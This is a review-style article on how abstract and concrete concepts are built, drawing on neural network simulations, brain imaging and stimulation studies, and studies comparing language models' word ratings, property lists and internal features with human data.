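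Each concept had three instances, such as three different hammers. To present an instance, the researchers activated 12 neurons in the first visual area and 12 in the area for hand movements. These neurons stood for features of what people see and do. The two kinds of concept differed only in how the instances overlapped:

| Neurons in each input area | Concrete concept | Abstract concept |
|---|---|---|
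| Shared by all three instances | 6 | 0 |
| Shared by each pair of instances only | 0 | 4 |
| Unique to each instance | 6 | 4 |
| Active for each instance | 12 | 12 |
| Different neurons used by the whole concept | 24 | 24 |

An instance of an abstract concept belongs to two pairs, so it has 12 neurons, four from each pair and four of its own. Abstract and concrete concepts had the same number of neurons, both per instance and per concept. This separates the pattern of overlap from the total number of features, which Plaut and Shallice had varied.

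The researchers presented every instance 4,000 times, and the network formed a circuit of strongly connected neurons for each one. They then counted the neurons that responded to more than one instance of the same concept. The central areas had 42.3 per cent more of these shared neurons than the input areas for concrete concepts, but 21.1 per cent fewer for abstract concepts.

The percentages make the difference look larger than it was, because abstract concepts started with 12 shared neurons in each input area and concrete concepts with six, and by the central areas the numbers no longer differed significantly. The more important difference was that concrete concepts had many neurons that responded to all three instances, whereas abstract concepts had very few.

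Shared neurons were also active more often during training in concrete concepts than in abstract ones, because each belonged to three instances rather than two. To check whether this extra activity explained the result, Henningsen-Schomers and Pulvermüller halved the training for concrete concepts, and the pattern stayed almost the same. But they couldn't separate the effect of a common core from the effect of sharing each feature among more instances, because they varied both together.

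### How a word can supply the missing core

An abstract concept could get its common core from its name. A parliamentary debate and a show of hands look different, but people call both democratic. Pulvermüller suggested in *The case of CAUSE* that a word could bind the partly shared features of an abstract concept, and later simulations tested the idea.

The binding depends on how often features occur together. Dobler, Stroppa and Pulvermüller (2026), in *What is so hard about abstract words, anyways?*, illustrate it with three beautiful things:

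| | Eye of a loved one | Sunset | Dance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round | yes | yes | no |
| Human | yes | no | yes |
| Moving | no | yes | yes |
| The word "beautiful" | yes | yes | yes |

"Round" and "human" occur together in only one of the three instances, so Hebbian learning connects them weakly. "Round" occurs with the word "beautiful" in two, so its connection to the word is stronger. "Human" and "moving" also become strongly connected to the word. If the network later receives a sunset and the word "beautiful" as input, the word can also activate the neurons for "human", which a sunset wouldn't activate by itself. The common features of a hammer occur together in every instance, so they can become connected with much less help from the word.

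*Influence of language on perception and concept formation* (Henningsen-Schomers, Garagnani and Pulvermüller, 2023) trained the same kind of network with and without words. In the training with words, each instance came with a fixed pattern in the areas for hearing and speech. The researchers then presented the instances without the word patterns and measured how far the network separated its concepts. The measure was the average distance between its responses to instances of different concepts, minus the average distance for instances of the same concept.

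Without words, this separation was moderate for concrete concepts and almost zero for abstract ones. Adding words made it much larger for both, and slightly larger for abstract concepts than for concrete ones. In the central areas, words increased the distance between different abstract concepts by 319 per cent and between concrete ones by 147 per cent. Part of this increase may have little to do with meaning, because learning a word makes the circuits bigger, and the measure gives larger distances when more neurons are active. But words also brought instances of the same concept closer together, by 37 per cent for abstract concepts and 31 per cent for concrete ones.

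A 2024 study by Dobler, Henningsen-Schomers and Pulvermüller examined whether the circuits could stay active after the input stopped, which the researchers treat as the network's version of working memory. *New paper*, an announcement from their university, Freie Universität Berlin, reports that abstract concepts learned without a word formed only weak circuits, whose activity soon died away. With a word, the circuits were larger and stayed active longer. Concrete concepts also benefited from words but could form lasting circuits without them. The researchers concluded that words support the formation of concrete concepts but enable the formation of abstract ones.

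The 2026 study followed the same process step by step. Even after 10,000 rounds of training without words, activity lasted an average of 5.9 time steps for concrete concepts and 3.9 for abstract ones. In another experiment, the network first learned concepts and words separately and then received them together. In this second stage, activity for abstract concepts lengthened from about three time steps to ten within 60 rounds. Over the same period, the network formed neurons that responded to all three instances of an abstract concept, which it had hardly any of before.

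Dobler and colleagues also measured how long the network took to connect a word with its concept, which they defined as the point when hearing the word activated at least 30 per cent of the concept's circuit. When the network learned words and concepts together from the start, this took about 41 rounds for concrete concepts and 51 for abstract ones. Learning the concepts first reduced the time for concrete words to about eight rounds but made no significant difference for abstract ones. After learning the concepts, the network already had a circuit to attach the word "hammer" to, but it still had to build most of the circuit for "beautiful".

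People also learn abstract words later. In data on nearly 12,000 words, adults recalled learning concrete words at an average age of 8.6 and abstract ones at 11.3, roughly 30 per cent later. The network learned abstract words about 25 per cent later when it learned concepts and words together, but when it learned the concepts first, abstract words took nearly seven times as long as concrete ones. Dobler and colleagues bring this second result close to the human figure by adding about 150 rounds of earlier learning to the times for both kinds of word. This is reasonable, since children also experience things before they can name them, but a different number of rounds would have given a different delay, so the agreement with human data is weak evidence for the model.

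### A difference put in by hand

The main objection to these simulations is that the researchers built in the difference by deciding that instances of concrete concepts would have a common core and instances of abstract ones would not. The simulations can show what follows from this pattern of overlap, but not whether real concepts have it. Henningsen-Schomers and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption still needs a systematic empirical test. The evidence they cite is indirect. When people list properties of abstract concepts, their answers vary more and depend more on context than for concrete ones.

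The assumption may also confuse abstractness with generality. Furniture is concrete, but a lamp, a rug and a wardrobe have little in common in appearance or use. Henningsen-Schomers and Pulvermüller say their patterns could represent either "chair", with three individual chairs as instances, or "furniture", with a chair, a sofa and a table. If the instances of general concrete concepts also overlap only in pairs, they should be as hard for the network as "democracy". Nobody seems to have tested whether family resemblance is more common among abstract concepts than among equally general concrete ones.

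The researchers also built the benefit of words into the simulations. A word was an identical pattern that accompanied every instance of a concept, which supplied the common feature that abstract concepts lacked. A bell that rang at every beautiful sight would presumably have had the same effect. Words are the most likely source of such a signal in human life, but the simulations don't show that language is necessary. Henningsen-Schomers and colleagues mention the psychologist Steven Pinker's point that people seem to have the concept of *Schadenfreude*, pleasure in someone else's misfortune, before they learn the German word. But people may have built the concept from other words they already knew, so the example doesn't rule out a role for language.

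Even with these assumptions, the simulations show that abstract concepts could be harder to learn and more dependent on words without having a special kind of primitive. Both kinds of concept used neurons for sight and movement, and only the overlap between instances differed. But the researchers trained concrete and abstract concepts in separate networks, and no input neuron belonged to more than one concept. The simulations therefore don't test whether "hammer" and "democracy" would share neurons in a brain that had learned both.

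## What abstract concepts are made of in the brain

Pulvermüller's networks used the same kinds of neuron for concrete and abstract concepts because the researchers chose the input. To find out what people's concepts contain, psychologists ask them what they associate with words and compare the answers with brain activity. Many now think that "hammer" and "justice" draw on the same kinds of experience, including sight, movement, emotion, social life and thought, but in different proportions.

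### Grounded cognition

The idea comes from grounded cognition, a family of theories in which people understand a word by partly re-enacting the experiences that gave it meaning. Understanding "hammer" would reactivate some of the brain systems used to see and grip one. In the older view, the brain turns experience into symbols that are separate from the senses.

Lawrence Barsalou extended grounded cognition to abstract concepts by adding introspection, people's experience of their own thoughts and feelings. Harpaintner, Trumpp and Kiefer (2018), in *The Semantic Content of Abstract Concepts*, give the example of "justice", which might bring to mind a court hearing with two opposing parties, the triumph of the winners and the shock of the losers. All of this is experience, though little of it has a fixed shape or colour. When Barsalou and a colleague asked people what came to mind for various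 words, concrete words such as "car" mainly brought up objects, places and behaviour, while abstract words such as "freedom" brought up mental states and social life.

Later theories disagree about whether abstract concepts depend most on emotion or on language and other people. Banks and colleagues think other people play a large role, because we often need someone to explain an abstract word or to agree with us on what it means. They cite a study in which people asked more questions and requested more clarification when a conversation turned to abstract sentences.

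### Binder's 65 features

In *Toward a brain-based componential semantic representation*, Binder, Conant and colleagues (2016) tried to list all the primitives that concepts are built from. They argued that ordinary features such as "has wings" can't be primitives, because a wing is as complex a concept as a bird. Instead, they chose 65 kinds of experience that probably have distinguishable systems in the brain. Of these, 33 concern the senses and movement, and the other 32 cover space, time, cause, social life, thought, emotion, drives and attention.

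More than 1,700 people rated 535 English words online, with about 29 usable sets of ratings per word. They judged from 0 to 6 how far they thought of the thing as, for example, having a characteristic colour or making them angry. Each word therefore has a profile of 65 numbers. Binder and colleagues sorted the words into 28 groups with similar profiles, and the averages for three of these groups show how the profiles work:

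| Feature | Party, festival, circus | Joy, gratitude, awe | Jealousy, guilt, envy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to see | 4.56 | 1.52 | 0.75 |
| Bright | 1.50 | 0.62 | 0.06 |
| Musical | 3.21 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Has consequences | 1.61 | 2.58 | 4.42 |
| Beneficial | 2.50 | 3.37 | 0.75 |
| Pleasant | 4.41 | 4.71 | 0.28 |
| Unpleasant | 0.38 | 0.29 | 4.80 |
| Makes you happy | 4.26 | 4.80 | 0.23 |
| Makes you angry | 0.34 | 0.29 | 3.79 |

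If we treat the first two columns as the profiles of "party" and "joy", then "party", the concrete word, scores three times as high on sight and over five times as high on music. But the two score almost the same on the emotional features, and every feature present in one is present to some degree in the other.

Across the whole set, 57 of the 65 features distinguished abstract nouns from living things and artefacts. Abstract nouns scored lower on nearly all the sensory features, and higher on those for time, cause and social life and on many of those for emotion. These are differences between averages, and individual groups of words often go against them. A group of concrete events that includes "debate" and "speech" averaged 3.70 for mental activity, while a group of abstract words that includes "hierarchy" and "paradox" averaged 2.19. The "joy" group was slightly more visual than the "debate"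 group, at 1.52 against 1.41. The ratings fit a single set of primitives that abstract and concrete concepts use in different proportions better than they fit two separate sets.

### What people list for abstract words

Because rating scales list the components for people to rate, it is useful to see which ones people come up with themselves. Harpaintner and colleagues asked 60 German speakers to give about four associations, properties or situations for each abstract noun they saw. The study used 296 nouns, and ten people responded to each. Two coders who didn't know the study's purpose sorted the answers. For "sympathy", they coded "hug" as a movement, "friends" as a social situation, "joy" as an internal state and "sun" as a verbal association.

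On average, 33.7 per cent of the answers for a noun were sensory or motor, 32.5 per cent were internal states or emotions, 26.0 per cent were verbal associations and 7.8 per cent were social situations. Most of the sensory and motor answers concerned sight or movement. The nouns varied enormously, with some getting no sensory or motor answers at all and one getting 91.6 per cent. They fell into three groups:

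| Examples | Number of nouns | Commonest kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| observation, fitness | 131 | sensory or motor (46%) |
| argument, nightmare | 113 | internal state or emotion (44%) |
| theory, dignity | 42 | verbal association (51%) |

So people associate abstract words with more than just other words. It is less clear whether their answers are part of a word's meaning. Someone might list "colourful painting" for "creativity", but we can understand "creativity" without thinking of a painting. The instructions also invited associations, and the coders agreed on only 77 per cent of the answers. Harpaintner and colleagues say that sensory and emotional answers are necessary for grounded theories, but that listing can't decide between those theories and their rivals.

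The study's listing task also had no concrete nouns for comparison. Banks and colleagues describe an experiment in which people named as many members as they could of both abstract and concrete categories. For both kinds of category, similarity in sensory and motor experience helped to predict people's answers, as did statistical relations between words in text.

### Emotion

In 2011, Stavroula Kousta, Gabriella Vigliocco and colleagues argued that emotion is an especially important ingredient of abstract concepts. They compared abstract and concrete words that were equally easy to picture and to put in a context. People recognised the abstract words faster, and their greater emotional content accounted for the difference. Neither dual coding theory nor context availability theory predicts that abstract words would be recognised faster.

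Vigliocco's team later found more activity for abstract words than for concrete ones in the rostral anterior cingulate cortex, an emotion-related area near the front of the brain. For abstract words, the activity varied with how positive or negative the word was.

This is good evidence that emotion contributes to many abstract concepts, but emotion can't be what makes a concept abstract, because some abstract concepts, such as "hierarchy" and "sum", carry little of it. Their group in Binder's ratings averaged 1.32 for happiness, compared with 4.26 for the group that includes "party".

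### Dimensions in patterns of brain activity

Researchers can look for dimensions in brain activity instead of starting with a list of features. *Measuring Abstract Concepts using fMRI and the Implicit Semantic Accessibility Procedure* (Vargas, 2022) describes an experiment Vargas ran with the psychologist Marcel Just, in which nine people thought about 28 abstract concepts, including "gravity", "ethics" and "gossip". Each concept appeared six times, for three seconds each time.

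A classifier ranked the 28 concepts by how well each one matched a new brain pattern. A score of 1 means the right concept always came first, and guessing gives 0.5. When the classifier was trained on the same person's brain patterns, it scored 0.82, which puts the right concept about sixth on average. When it was trained only on the other eight people's patterns, it scored 0.74, which puts the right concept about eighth. So different people's brain patterns for concepts like "ethics" have a good deal in common.

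Vargas and Just then used factor analysis, a method that looks for a few dimensions behind a large number of measurements. They could interpret four dimensions, and ten other people rated the concepts on the three that concerned meaning:

| Dimension | Concepts at the two ends | Variation explained | Correlation with ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal or perceptual | faith, gravity | 10.0% | .63 |
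| External or internal to oneself | causality, sadness | 7.9% | .59 |
| Social content | gossip, multiplication | 6.9% | .55 |
| Word length | acceleration, heat | 8.4% | not rated |

The ratings support the labels, which the researchers had chosen after seeing the results. But word length explained more of the variation than two of the three dimensions of meaning did. Word length and the three dimensions together explained only a third of the variation, so the dimensions are far from a complete set of primitives. They still seem robust, since *Similarities and differences in the neural representations of abstract concepts* found the same three in speakers of English and Mandarin, along with a fourth for how much a concept depends on rules.

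An earlier paper, *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation* (Just, Cherkassky and colleagues, 2010), also used factor analysis of brain scans, but found three quite different dimensions for concrete nouns: manipulation, shelter and eating. This doesn't show that abstract and concrete concepts have different primitives, because factor analysis can only find dimensions on which the words in the experiment differ. None of the 28 abstract concepts is edible, so eating couldn't have emerged as a dimension, and physical objects probably differ too little in social content for it to emerge either. To compare the two kinds of concept fairly, researchers would have to analyse both in the same experiment.

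### Experience compared with categories and word statistics

Researchers can also use Binder's ratings to test whether the brain represents concepts by experience or in some other way. *Concept-Level Semantic Representations Remain Decodable in Chronic Post-Stroke Aphasia* describes three kinds of model. A taxonomic model treats "hammer" and "saw" as similar because both are tools. A word-based model treats them as similar if they appear in similar contexts in a large body of text. An experiential model compares what people see, do and feel with each. Each model gives a table of similarities between concepts, and researchers use representational similarity analysis to find which table best matches the one from brain activity.

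Leonardo Fernandino, Binder and colleagues ran this comparison with fMRI in 2022. In most of the areas they examined, which combine information from several senses, the experiential model clearly outperformed the other two, which showed little sign of contributing independently. The result held separately for object nouns and event nouns. This strongly supports experiential features as a general code, but a good match for an event noun such as "party" wouldn't show that the same code extends to "justice".

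Later work gives word statistics a larger role. *Experientially-grounded and distributional semantic vectors uncover dissociable representations of conceptual categories* also found experiential information across several areas, but the word-based model captured the similarities in part of the left inferior frontal gyrus. In *Modelling brain representations of abstract concepts*, people used abstract nouns in a story, and a word-based model predicted their brain patterns in the inferior parietal cortex. Concepts may therefore be built partly from language, perhaps more so when they are abstract.

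### Part of the meaning, or a by-product?

Critics of grounded cognition object that activity in a sensory area may be a by-product of understanding a word. Someone may understand "justice" first and then picture a courtroom. Vargas and Just's participants could easily have done this, since they had written down three properties of each concept beforehand and were told to think about those properties.

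Ulrich, Harpaintner and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect experiential grounding*, used a task that gave people less reason to form mental images. They scanned 51 psychologists and psychology students while they saw terms such as "flashback" for 0.4 seconds each, mixed with made-up words. Participants pressed a button only for the made-up words, so finger movements wouldn't affect the results for the real terms. The researchers then looked for brain areas where terms that were similar in a word-based model also had similar activity patterns.

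The largest matching area was mainly in the visual cortex. Of all the matching tissue, 84 per cent was also active when the same people looked at pictures, and 9 per cent when they squeezed a ball. The 84 per cent figure may overstate the role of vision, because looking at pictures also activated parts of the frontal and parietal lobes.

Oddly, visual areas reflect similarities that a model learned from text alone. Ulrich and colleagues suggest an explanation they call indirect grounding, in which people learn how words correspond to sights for things they have seen, then extend this correspondence to things they haven't. For example, someone who has never seen a zebra could picture one from words such as "horse" and "stripes". This would mean that visual activity for an abstract word could come from language instead of from the experiences in which a person learned the word. The match between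 brain and model did not differ significantly between graduate psychologists and students, although the graduates had more concrete experience of the terms.

Ulrich and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is only correlational. To show that brain activity is part of a word's meaning, researchers have to interfere with that activity. Mancano and Papagno (2025), in *Emotional and Social Dimension of Abstract Concepts Meet with Interoception*, did this for interoception, the perception of the body's internal state, such as the heartbeat. People associate abstract concepts, especially emotional ones, with interoception more than they do concrete concepts. The experiment interfered with activity in the anterior insula, a fold of the brain that many researchers think is important for bodily feeling.

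Twenty-five people received 15 minutes of magnetic pulses over the anterior insula on each side of the head. For comparison, they also received sham stimulation with a wooden block between the coil and the scalp. Afterwards they did two tasks:

- They counted their heartbeats without taking their pulse. Someone who counts 45 of 60 beats scores 0.75.
- They chose which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. The words in each trial concerned emotions, social life or everyday objects.

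Real stimulation on the right made people worse at counting their heartbeats, but stimulation on the left had no significant effect. In the word task, real stimulation did not affect emotional or social words significantly more than words for objects. But among the abstract words, people normally responded faster to those rated more emotional or social, and stimulating the right side removed this advantage (p = .04 for emotion and .03 for social content).

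This is the right kind of experiment, but the evidence is weak. The effects on the word task were only just significant and appeared with ratings but not with categories. The pulses also produced the strongest electric field in the neighbouring inferior frontal gyrus, and field strength there predicted the changes in heartbeat counting almost exactly as well as field strength in the insula. Even the insula's role in bodily feeling is uncertain. *Functional Architecture of the Human Insula Revealed by Causal Intracranial Mapping* mentions reports of people who still had feelings after extensive damage to the anterior insula on both sides.

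There is also some causal evidence for number. The intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the back of the brain, helps people process quantities. *In search of different categories of abstract concepts* cites an experiment using magnetic pulses that implicated this area in understanding words such as "immensity". It also cites a patient with damage to the parietal lobes who had trouble with words for quantities, while a patient with semantic dementia did not. One patient of each kind is limited evidence, but if parietal activity were only a by-product of understanding these words, that wouldn't explain why parietal damage makes them harder to understand.

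Logical words such as "not" may be the hardest for grounded cognition to explain. Banks and colleagues describe experiments in which people took longer to cancel a movement while processing a negative sentence, which might mean that "not" uses the same system as stopping an action. However, negative sentences also take more effort to understand, and that alone could explain the delay.

### Several kinds of abstract concept

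"Joy", "immensity", "friendship" and "theory" are all abstract, but they may have less in common with one another than some of them have with concrete concepts. The three profiles from Binder's ratings show how this could happen. We measure the distance between two profiles by subtracting the matching numbers, squaring the differences, adding them and taking the square root. The abstract "joy" group is 4.4 from the concrete "party" group but 9.2 from the "jealousy" group, which is also abstract.

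But five of the nine features in the table concern emotion or value, which favours this result. Adding the rest of the 33 sensory and motor features would probably move "party" further from "joy". So whether abstract concepts form one kind depends partly on which features we count.

*In search of different categories of abstract concepts* looked for separate kinds of abstract concepts by scanning the brains of 36 people as they silently read pairs of nouns. Activity on the side of the left anterior temporal lobe fell after pairs of emotions or attitudes, but not after pairs of human actions, such as "punishment", or cognitions, such as "logic". The difference between emotions and cognitions was 5.25 standard deviations, which is so large for a brain-imaging study that its direction is more believable than its size. This area, at least, doesn't respond to all abstract concepts in the same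 way. Cognitions such as "mystery" and "logic" may also have too little in common for one to dampen the response to the other.

Borsa, Arioli and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Multidimensionality of Abstract Concepts*, measured how far each concept depends on a single kind of experience. Participants rated 807 mostly abstract Italian nouns from 1 to 7 on eight dimensions, such as social, moral and quantitative. The researchers then calculated each noun's exclusivity:

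exclusivity = 100 × (highest rating − lowest rating) / sum of all eight ratings

A noun rated 7 on one dimension and 1 on the other seven would score 100 × 6/14, or about 43, and a noun rated the same on every dimension would score 0. The actual scores ran from 5.5 for "deprivation" to 35.8 for "noun". Three-quarters were 20.3 or lower, so most of the concepts drew on several kinds of experience.

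The dimensions formed two loose groups. Introspection, mental states, social life and morality often occurred in the same concepts. For example, "crime" is both social and moral, though "meeting" is mainly social. Quantity, space, theory and economics also often occurred together, but less strongly.

This variety is compatible with the theory that abstract and concrete concepts share the same primitives. Concrete concepts vary too. People know animals partly by how they move and tools partly by how to hold them, yet few researchers conclude that animals and tools have separate primitives. But variety makes the theory harder to test, because an experiment with many emotional words could find that emotion distinguishes abstract concepts from concrete ones, and one with many scientific words could find that it doesn't.

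### Features that researchers choose

Binder and colleagues used ratings of every word on the same 65 features, so they couldn't have detected a feature of "justice" that was missing from the list. Their method assumes that all concepts are built from the same features, and measures how much of each feature a concept has.

The list also has 15 features for vision but only one for mental activity, so it captures the difference between a crow and a carrot in far more detail than the difference between a belief and an idea. This imbalance alone could make abstract concepts appear to have fewer ingredients.

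Some of the features also seem no more primitive than "has wings". One is whether a thing has human-like intentions, plans or goals, and another is whether an event involves interaction between people. Binder and colleagues could reply that the questionnaire's wording is only a way to measure the real primitives, which are brain systems such as the network people use to work out what others are thinking. This defence is reasonable where the system is well established. But they admit that the brain's systems for the timing and duration of events are not yet clear, and that studies of reasoning, deciding and similar kinds of thought point to one largely shared network.

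The 65 features are also not independent. "Pleasant" and "makes you happy" overlapped more than any other pair, and 16 underlying factors explained 81 per cent of the variation. The features don't meet Leask and colleagues' conditions for the true units of a network, because a smaller set captures much of the same information and some of the features may have parts.

Such features can predict behavior, which is a better reason to take them seriously. *Reward as a facet of word meaning* points out that Binder's team didn't check whether their ratings predict performance in word tasks. Binder and colleagues do describe a similar test by Sebastian Crutch's team, who had people rate 400 nouns on features such as emotion, time, morality and social interaction. Similarity on these features predicted how well a patient with severe language loss understood abstract nouns, while similarity based on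 word statistics did not.

*The Primacy of Experience in Language Processing* reports a related result for semantic priming, in which people respond faster to a word if a related word came just before it. Priming depended mainly on how similar the experiences associated with the two words were. This makes it harder to dismiss experiential features as the researchers' invention, though people could have learned some of those similarities through language.

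## Whether language models draw on the same ingredients

A language model trained only on text has no sensory experience of hammers. If concrete concepts depend on sensory primitives, and text can't supply them, the model should do worse with "hammer" than with "justice". Researchers can test this by giving models the same tasks they give people, such as rating how strongly a word relates to sight or emotion, or listing the properties of a concept.

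The prediction has mostly failed. Early models rated sensory and bodily content less well than emotional content, but some larger text-only models now rate sensory content well. When models list properties, their lists are less similar to people's for abstract words than for concrete ones.

### Ratings of sensory and emotional content

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from four models. GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone, while GPT-4 and Gemini also learned from images. When asked how much they experienced a word through the senses or the body, the models replied that they had no body, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" do.

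The researchers compared four models with people on 18 rating scales. For each scale, they checked whether a model's ratings matched individual people's ratings as closely as people's ratings matched one another. The seven non-sensory scales gave 28 comparisons, one for each model on each scale.

| Kind of rating | Examples | Comparisons with no sign that the model fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Non-sensory | pleasantness, size, concreteness | 16 of 28 |
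| Sensory | touch, smell, sight | 4 of 24 |
| Motor | use of the hands, use of the feet | 2 of 20 |

All six successes on the sensory and motor scales came from GPT-4 and none from the text-only models. GPT-4's ratings correlated with average human ratings at .93 for pleasantness, .76 for touch and .66 for use of the hands and arms.

These figures compare kinds of rating, not kinds of concept, since "hammer" has a rating for pleasantness and "justice" has one for sight. Xu and colleagues found no clear overall effect of a word's concreteness on how well models matched people. On the sensory scales, the match may even have been better for concrete words. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an early version of the study, reported a worse match for abstract words in general, but the published analysis doesn't support that. So the models' lack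 of senses showed up as poor sensory ratings, but not as a special difficulty with concrete words.

Later models do much better on the senses. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) compares ratings from 21 models with human ratings of 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as how strongly a word relates to colour or to human emotion. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, correlated with the human ratings at .76 on average. The researchers estimate that ratings from two separate groups of people would correlate at about .87, which is the ceiling for any model. The table breaks down the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and three text-only models.

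| Model | Sensory | Motor | Internal | Social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | .84 | .58 | .79 | .83 |
| Qwen3 8B (text only) | .81 | .38 | .72 | .83 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (text only) | .73 | .50 | .75 | .83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (text only) | −.16 | .53 | .74 | .71 |

The larger Llama model learned from text alone and gives good sensory ratings, so text contains a great deal of information about how things look, sound and feel. The smallest Llama model, also trained only on text, gives good ratings for emotion but useless ones for the senses. Small models may fail to extract the sensory information or to express it as a rating. Motor ratings remain weak. They didn't consistently improve with model size, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only .12, although this result rests on a single scale for movement.

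Relative to the human ceiling, the models were also about as good at rating abstract words as at rating words in general. On the more abstract half of the nouns, their average correlation fell from .63 to .54, but the ceiling also fell, from .87 to .75, so the models reached about 72 per cent of it in both cases.

### What models list for abstract words

The same 21 models did much worse when they had to come up with properties themselves. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them the listing task that Harpaintner's team had given to German speakers, using 293 of its abstract nouns, translated into English. Each model listed four properties for each noun and repeated the task ten times, to match the ten people who had responded to each noun. Another language model then sorted the properties into the original four categories.

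| Share of properties | People | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory or motor | 33.7% | 31.1% | 30.4% | 35.2% |
| Internal state or emotion | 32.5% | 13.5% | 13.5% | 7.6% |
| Social situation | 7.8% | 10.5% | 7.8% | 9.1% |
| Verbal association | 26.0% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 47.9% |

The models listed fewer emotions and internal states than people did, and more verbal associations. Their overall share of sensory and motor properties was close to the human one, but averages can match even when the shares for individual words differ widely. Suppose 50 per cent of people's answers are sensory for "fitness", 30 per cent for "argument" and 10 per cent for "theory". A model with 10, 30 and 50 per cent for the same words would have the same average, but its correlation with people would be −1.

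Chlapanis and colleagues therefore calculated this kind of correlation for each category and averaged the four results. The best model, Llama 3.1 70B, reached only .38, compared with an estimated ceiling of .97 for two groups of people. Larger models were not reliably better. Gemma 3 27B scored .20, below the .27 of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B. The models' lists also resembled one another more than they resembled people's lists.

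The ceiling of .97 may be too high, because it assumes that both groups answer in the same language and that the same coders sort the answers. The models answered in English instead of German, and a different coder sorted their answers. The sorting also takes judgement, and two of the researchers agreed on how to sort only 69 per cent of the models' properties. Sharing a language and a coder could make the models look more like one another and less like people.

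A second experiment largely answers this objection. It used clues from a study by Kelly and colleagues, in which people gave five clues to a word's meaning so that someone else could guess the word. The model that sorted these clues matched the original human labels 69 per cent of the time, slightly more often than two human coders had matched each other. The best correlation for abstract words was still .37, against a ceiling of .92.

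This experiment also included concrete words, and all 21 models matched people better on those. The models' average correlation with people was .44 for concrete words and .26 for abstract ones. The human ceiling for concrete words was also .92, so the models fell far short on both. Most of the gap between models and people seems to come from something general about how models list properties, with an additional problem for abstract words. Chlapanis and colleagues instead conclude that the gap is specific to abstract concepts.

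### Why the lists differ from people's

The additional problem is surprising because several theories hold that abstract concepts depend more on language than concrete ones do. If so, a system that learned mainly from language should handle abstract concepts such as "justice" best.

The ratings suggest that models have information about emotion, which many abstract concepts draw on, so a lack of it probably doesn't explain why their lists differ from people's. Even Llama 3.1 8B, which failed on the senses, correlated with people at .74 for internal states. The contrast between the two tasks also holds when the words are the same. On the 93 nouns and three categories shared by the rating task and the first listing task, models reached 78 per cent of the human ceiling for ratings but only 32 per cent for listing. The models therefore have much of the relevant information but don't produce it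 in the way people do.

Post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, could be partly responsible. For example, it might discourage a model from writing about feelings. Chlapanis and colleagues compared two models before and after post-training, with the same prompt:

| Model | Correlation with people | Internal states | Verbal associations |
|---|---|---|---|
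| Qwen3 8B, before | .45 | 22.5% | 48.9% |
| Qwen3 8B, after | .36 | 17.6% | 44.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B, before | .41 | 23.9% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B, after | .37 | 17.1% | 41.9% |

Both models were more like people before post-training, but they were still far below the ceiling and listed at least as many verbal associations. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier versions needed three worked examples to follow the instructions, and their answers varied with which examples the researchers chose.

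The task could also be at fault. If a model lists the easiest associations first, asking for only four properties might leave out emotions. Asking for 12 properties raised Claude Opus 4.6's correlation from .27 to .35, but internal states still made up only 16.5 per cent of its answers. Asking for whatever an ordinary person would think of raised Claude's correlation to .34 but made almost no difference for GPT-5.4. Asking models to recall personal experiences of the concept made the answers of all three tested models less like people's.

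Another possibility is that ten lists from one model vary less than lists from ten people. But combining the answers of all 21 models gave a correlation of only .39.

Each of these explanations accounts for at most a small part of the gap. A more general explanation is that models learn by predicting text, so when given "justice" they tend to produce words that often occur near it, whereas a person may think of being treated unfairly. This fits the excess of verbal associations, but nobody has tested it directly.

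The result is some evidence against the idea that people's abstract concepts consist mainly of links between words. If they did, we would expect models' lists to be much closer to people's. The result is weaker evidence against theories that people need language to acquire abstract concepts, because a concept learned through conversation can still contain emotion.

### Features that track human ratings

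Chlapanis and colleagues also looked inside two of the models, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, for features that correspond to the ingredients of human concepts. They used published sparse autoencoders and selected features in four steps:

1. They chose 425 nouns that scored highly in existing human ratings for sensory and motor content, emotion or social content, or that were very abstract.
2. For each noun, another language model wrote ten sentences that ended in it. One of those for "surprise" described friends who jump out of the dark on someone's birthday. The researchers removed the final noun and recorded which features were active where the model was about to produce it.
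3. They took each feature's median activity over the ten sentences. A feature became a candidate for a category if its median was above zero for at least five of the category's nouns.
4. They measured the candidates again while the model was about to list properties for the 751 rated nouns, and correlated each candidate's activity with the human ratings.

For most of the scales, the best feature's correlation with human ratings was between .6 and .8. Correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time. Choosing the best of many candidates inflates a correlation, but not enough to explain these figures. With 751 words, the best of 100,000 unrelated features would typically reach only about .16.

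A feature can correlate with a human rating without being the ingredient that the rating describes. One feature correlated with sensory ratings at .58 but seemed to respond mainly to edible things. Foods have strong tastes and smells, so a feature for food would correlate with sensory ratings even if the model had no general feature for taste. Another feature correlated with ratings for social content at .38 but responded mainly to words for family and kinship. The feature that correlated with ratings for time seemed to respond to advantages and setbacks.

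The researchers then steered Gemma 3 4B by fixing one feature at a high value while it listed properties. They used the best feature for each of five kinds of content:

| Feature | Change in the properties listed |
|---|---|
| Sensory | 5.3% more sensory or motor |
| Motor | 4.7% more sensory or motor |
| Internal | 9.4% more internal states |
| Social | 14.7% more social situations |
| Space, quantity and time | 1.7% more verbal associations |

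All the changes were in the expected direction, so the features can influence what the model writes. But the researchers treat this only as a check on their labels, because forcing a feature to a high value can change the output even if the model normally makes little use of that feature. They also note that both models come from the same family, that the features are not specific to a single category, and that a sparse autoencoder can miss information that the model has.

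### Having a feature and using it

A model can contain information about a property and still fail to use it. Gemma 3 4B's explicit sensory ratings were useless, correlating with people's at −.09, but the model contained the food feature, which correlated with sensory ratings at .58. A researcher who only asked the model for ratings would conclude that it had no sensory information, while one who only looked at its features might conclude that it used sensory information much as people do.

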